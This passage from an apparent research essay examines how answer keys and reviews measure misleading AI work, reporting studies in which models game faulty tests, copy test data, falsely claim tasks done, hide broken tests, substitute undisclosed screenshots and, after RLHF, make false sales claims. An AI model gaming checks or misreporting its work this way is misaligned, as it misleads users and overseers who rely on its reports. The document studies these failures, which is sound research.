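Experiments on tasks with a key seem more likely to understate how often people approve misleading reports when the work is long and open-ended. Experimenters can lift time limits and let raters see hidden passages, and could measure the effect of time limits by giving some raters three minutes and others a day. In open-ended work, more time cannot make up for missing criteria or reveal work that no one was shown. But this argument is about incentives and does not estimate how often such approvals happen.

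### When few wrong outputs remain

Keyed tasks become less useful for this research as models improve. Researchers studying misleading outputs need wrong answers, and there are few of them on a saturated benchmark, where the best models get nearly everything right. *benchmarking real work* mentions the impressive results that models now achieve on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics.

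On 250 questions, a model that is wrong half the time gives 125 wrong outputs, while one that is wrong 4% of the time gives 10. With 10 wrong outputs, a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 60% would have a 95% margin of error of about 43 points. Collecting 100 wrong outputs from the more accurate model would take about 2,500 questions. Raters would not have to judge all 2,500 outputs, because the key shows which are wrong, but someone would have to write and check the questions. Errors in the key also make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong as a model improves.

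Researchers can use weaker models instead, as Wen and colleagues did with models of 7 billion parameters. These models give plenty of wrong answers but may be less skilled at making them convincing. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, and that methods tested on models weaker than people may fail on stronger ones.

With harder questions, a study can still use a strong model, but both the key and the raters become less reliable. Experts find it harder to write correct answers, as the errors in FrontierMath showed, and raters may understand so little that their approvals are guesses. At the extreme, there is no key. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that supervising a system less capable than people should not be very hard, because a person can often read what it did and see whether something is wrong, but that supervisors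 have no way to obtain the truth about a system smarter than they are.

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says a test task should come from the real world, be too difficult for people to judge without help, and have some kind of ground truth. He calls finding such tasks "the whole problem", since tasks difficult enough to be worth testing tend to lack a key.

Researchers have proposed some partial solutions. *Benchmarking real work* proposes having engineers save a project's state before they start a job, then giving the same job to an agent. An engineer who has just finished the work should be able to judge the agent's version in less than 5% of the time the job took. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching. They also suggest research projects that people completed after the model's training data ends, so the results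 are known but the model has not seen them. Each newer model's training data will cover more of these projects, so researchers will have to keep finding new ones.

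## Studies that compare the checkable score with a fuller judgement

Researchers can test how far a checkable score carries over to open-ended work by grading the same outputs twice, once against an answer key and once by the standard people apply when they use the work. Software suits this comparison because tests can grade a change to a program automatically, but the program's maintainers must still decide whether to accept it.

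### Code changes that pass the tests

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has made the comparison twice. In its *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, which came from those developers' solutions. METR discarded runs in which the agent found the original solution online.

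The agent passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 attempts, each at a different task, and asked whether the project could accept the code without substantial further work. None qualified, although four had passed the tests.

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
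| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with working code but was a poor indicator of the other faults. One of the four passing attempts also had a fault in its core function that the tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took.

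Four attempts is a small sample. Even if half of all passing attempts were acceptable, four rejections in a row would happen one time in 16. The reviewers were also METR staff, not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source projects, each with tests for a fix. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects, covering 95 of the problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes.

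The maintainers, who were not told who had written each change, also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. Maintainers' decisions are therefore noisy, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50% after this adjustment.

The models' changes passed the tests on about 56% of the problems on average. The maintainers' acceptance rate, adjusted for noise in their decisions, was 24 percentage points lower (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that, even allowing for this noise, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass.

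Some of these rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. In others, the change broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, despite passing the tests. Tests that pass a change that doesn't work are faulty, like the test suites described earlier. A badly written change that works passes correctly, because the tests don't check the style and conventions that the maintainer also considers. Either way, an experiment that used the tests as its answer key would count a rater's approval of the change as correct.

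METR warns against reading the gap between the benchmark score and the maintainers' judgement as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might prevent many of the faults. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents. The maintainers were reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human changes. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents.

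The gap between test scores and maintainers' judgements seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year. When METR included only the models that had been the best at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the data are weak evidence that the gap will grow. Companies have since replaced all five models, and newer ones may do better or worse.

### Maintainers as raters

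METR treats the maintainers' verdict as the standard, so a change that passes the tests but is rejected by the maintainers counts as a false pass. If the tests were the standard, the same change would count as correct and the rejection as an error, but choosing one judgement as the standard does not make it more accurate.

Dividing by 68% corrects for good changes that maintainers reject, but not for bad changes that they accept. Suppose they accept 40 of 100 AI-written changes. Dividing by 0.68 gives an estimate that 59% were good. If they also accept 10% of bad changes, Rogan and Gladen's correction gives $(0.40-0.10)/(0.68-0.10)$, or 52%. If they accept 30% of bad changes, it gives 26%. So the more often agents' code misleads maintainers into accepting bad changes, the more the adjusted figure overstates the share of good ones.

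The 31 changes that had failed the tests offer a little evidence about how often maintainers approve bad changes. They covered 27 problems, and maintainers approved a failing change for only one of them, or 3.7%. METR thinks that change was good and the tests wrongly rejected it, but it could also be a bad change that the maintainer missed. Even if it was bad, the rate is far below the 30% to 48% of wrong programs that Wen and colleagues' student raters approved.

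With only 27 problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers also knew their projects well, and the human fixes averaged only 17 changed lines. No model was trained to win these maintainers' approval, so the figure measures how well they judge ordinary output. Measuring how easily they could be misled would require more changes with known bugs, preferably from models before and after such training.

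The 68% comes from 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error estimates don't include. If the true rate were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 17 points, and if it were 81%, about 30.

### A practitioner's account of work that is hard to check

A review like METR's takes many hours from people who already know the project. For most open-ended work, nobody has made a comparable measurement, and much of the evidence comes from people who use the models heavily. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, described working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In his experience, models' ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to do the work, especially where the work is hard to check.

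In one case, he asked a model to set up new computers with an existing script. The script reported errors, but the model said only that the job was done. In another, he asked a model to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can handle several operations at once. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, and did not admit until he asked directly that it had not done the conversion.

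Greenblatt found that a second model could catch many of these problems if he told it to review the work critically and distrust the first model's description. But reviewers were more likely to miss cheating when he didn't tell them what kind to look for, and persuasive write-ups sometimes convinced them anyway. This weakens any study of open-ended work that uses a language model as its more reliable judge.

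These are one practitioner's observations, without a count of how many tasks went wrong. He saw most of the overselling on large, difficult or hard-to-check tasks, and these properties often occur together, so his experience cannot show that difficulty of checking is the cause. He may also have missed some overselling, but his demanding way of using models probably produces more failures than most users would see.

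In a reply to Redwood Research's post, an employee of an AI company accepted that the behaviour was real and more common than they had thought. They added that Greenblatt's way of using models elicits it more reliably than most, and that the models seem to follow learned habits without planning to deceive. They also said that models generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed with this last point, but was less sure that models never try to hide mistakes.

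A count of misleading outputs depends on how readily the model admits mistakes, but not on whether it plans to mislead. If the model usually answers direct questions honestly, raters who can question it should approve fewer wrong outputs than raters who see only the finished report. Questioning was less useful to Bowman and colleagues' participants, because their older assistant tended to make its later answers fit its earlier mistakes.

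Other replies to Redwood Research's post questioned how distinctive or lasting the problem is. One reader argued that employees of large organisations also hide mistakes to look competent, and that this may be cheaper to correct in a model than in an organisation. Another pointed to Anthropic's claim that its next model, Opus 4.7, had improved on many of these behaviours. Anthropic sells the model, but Greenblatt also saw about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is almost as hard as doing the work.

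Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thinks models that try hard and still fail may be the more serious problem because their failures are harder to notice. Such a model could make innocent mistakes and produce research that convinces both people and itself. If Dai is right, training models to be more honest about their work would leave some of the most persuasive errors in place.

### False claims in a sales conversation

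The experiments in *Machine Bullshit* are more like conversation than multiple-choice questions are, but they still have an answer key for one fact. An assistant in a simulated online shop helps a customer choose between three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant also has a table of features, some of which may be unspecified. In one scenario, the customer wants a television with an OLED screen, and the table doesn't give the screen type for two of the televisions.

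The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In the first, the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In the second, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, it left the feature unspecified. A language model then read the assistant's reply and recorded whether it claimed that the product had the feature, lacked it, or might or might not have it. This step still requires judgement about what the reply claims, but whether the claim is justified can be checked against the table.

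| What the table shows | Assistant claims the product has the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b. Llama-2-7b changed similarly, with false claims about missing features rising from 18.8% to 70.9%. The researchers also estimated what the models "believed" from the models' probabilities for multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had reduced the models' commitment to reporting the truth more than it had confused them about what was true.

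This addresses part of the dispute over Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, where the model usually lacked the passage it needed. In the shop, the assistant had the table and could have told the truth, but training for customer satisfaction made it do so less often. Neither side of the dispute tried a run with a fully informed model and a reward that could not check its claims, and such a run might therefore also produce more false claims. But the customers did not have the table, so they were like raters who cannot see the story at all, a worse position than that of Wen and colleagues' raters.

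The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose along with the false claims. The published figures don't separate satisfaction with true claims from satisfaction with false ones, so they don't give a false positive rate.

The researchers also estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of the customer's choice. For paltering, or misleading with true statements, the estimated loss rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after, on the study's own scale. For unverified claims, it hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53. An answer key that marks only false statements would miss paltering, the kind that became most harmful.

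The evidence about these kinds of language is weaker than the evidence about false claims, because a language model did the labelling and people barely agreed on what counted (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, close to chance). The language model matched the majority of people 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed.

The four kinds of language the study tracked became about 45% more frequent on average in the shop scenarios, compared with 9% in a broader set covering 100 assistant roles and 6% on political questions. The shop scenarios come from the same earlier project as the trained models, so the habits probably transferred only partly to other kinds of conversation. A large effect on a task close to the training may poorly predict the size of the effect elsewhere.

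### Cheating and inventing answers across models

If the models that cheat most on checkable tasks also mislead people most in other work, those tasks could help rank models even if the two rates differ. In 2026, researchers looked for this pattern across 20 models, using two tasks that invite cheating and two that invite overconfidence.

One cheating task asked for a function that recognises prime numbers, with a faulty test that required 7 not to be prime. The other asked the model to find a secret number with 15 guesses and unreliable hints, while the number was in a file it could read. To test for overconfidence, the researchers asked how to use a command-line tool that does not exist, and counted the answers that gave instructions without a caveat. They also showed each model a record in which it had sped up some software but broken a test, then asked it to describe the changes and checked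 whether it mentioned the broken test.

Models that often invented instructions for the nonexistent tool also cheated often on the prime-number task. The correlation was highly significant, but it came mostly from the models at the extremes and disappeared among those in the middle. The link between hiding the broken test and cheating was only moderate, and 20 models were too few to establish it. The researchers thought the broken test was the cleaner measure of overconfidence and counted its weaker link to cheating as evidence against a general tendency.

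They also noticed that models from OpenAI and Google tended to score high on both cheating and invention, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored low on both. Differences between developers could produce the whole correlation. Suppose two developers have ten models each, and every model from the first both cheats and invents more than every model from the second. Even if the two behaviours are unrelated within each developer's models, the rank correlation across all 20 will be about 0.75, which will look highly significant.

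The correlation is also weak evidence about open-ended work, because the researchers know the correct answers to the tasks on both sides, such as that 7 is prime and that the tool does not exist. They did not compare cheating with the quality of advice or long reports, or ask whether users believed the invented instructions. The result is useful evidence of some transfer between very different checkable tasks, but testing transfer to open-ended work would also require measuring misleading outputs on that work.

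A stronger test would change one thing about a single model, for example by training it to cheat on programming tasks, and then measure how it reports on unrelated work. Countdown-Code did this, but both the training tasks and the test tasks had automatic checks.

### Putting a key inside open-ended work

Researchers can also make part of an open-ended task checkable. One method compares the results of two scorers, one that is easy for a model to game and one that is harder. SpecBench does this with visible and hidden tests, but the method also applies to tasks that are harder to specify.

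In a small 2026 pilot, a researcher asked models to improve a spam filter by adding about ten new and varied examples to its instructions. The filter was itself a language model, and its instructions already contained a few examples. The models could see the filter's test messages, so they could raise its score without improving the filter by copying those messages into the instructions. The easily gamed scorer measured the share of test messages the filter classified correctly, while the more robust one checked whether the added examples were really new. After each attempt, the researcher complained that some examples were identical to test messages and asked for replacements.

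| Model | Runs that copied test messages | Copying runs that disclosed it | Copying runs that did it again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | None to disclose | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | None to disclose | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

With 20 runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and the difference between Gemini and Qwen could easily be chance. The pilot also did not measure the gap between the two scores, which would have required running each improved filter on messages the models had not seen.

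The method measures how much of an apparent success is real, on a task that resembles ordinary work. Its weakness is that someone must build the robust scorer. For the spam filter, new messages with known labels would be enough. For a strategy memo, the robust scorer is probably an expert with plenty of time, who may make the same mistakes as the hurried rater. A scorer also becomes less robust once developers optimise against it. Greenblatt reports that reviewing models were worse at judging a project's quality when the system doing the work had already used similar reviews to decide what to do next.

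A second method is to check individual claims in a report. One reader of Redwood Research's post said that several times a week, Opus 4.6 breaks something and then claims that the test was already failing. Running the test on the old version of the program would settle that claim, even if nobody could judge the work as a whole. Researchers can also arrange for a particular claim to be false. In one experiment, they asked models to redesign a web page and take a screenshot of it, on a computer that lacked the software to take one. In 22 of 175 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro supplied a substitute image without saying so.

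To measure how often such reports mislead people, a researcher would show them to readers and ask whether they believe the screenshot is real. The false positive rate for that claim is the share of readers who believe it when the report hides the substitution. This lets researchers study long, realistic reports without deciding whether each one is good overall.

But the claims that researchers can check most easily are also the easiest for readers to verify and for developers to train models to get right. A model could learn to report accurately which tests it ran and still exaggerate what the results mean. The rate of misleading statements among checkable claims would then underestimate the rate in the rest of the report. Omissions are even harder to check. Researchers could plant a known gap in the data, like the missing attendance records in the clinic example, and count the reports that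 mention it, but this tests only for the kinds of gaps they thought to plant.

A third method uses later outcomes as the answer key. In a study of misleading outputs, raters would have to record their approval before the outcome was known. A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested that companies could collect more outcomes by having the model ask users later how its advice turned out.

Luck can distort an answer key based on whether forecasts come true. Suppose half of a model's forecasts are sound and come true 80% of the time, while the unsound half come true 50% of the time. About 29% of the false forecasts will then be sound. If raters approve 80% of sound forecasts and 40% of unsound ones, their measured false positive rate will be 51%, not the 40% rate at which they approve unsound forecasts. Collecting more forecasts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer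 to 40%, so the researcher would also need to estimate how often sound forecasts fail.

By the time the outcomes arrive, developers may have replaced the model, and users may have acted on its advice in ways that changed the result. Greenblatt warns that if developers train on these late outcomes, models could learn to tamper with the evidence that will later be used to judge their success.
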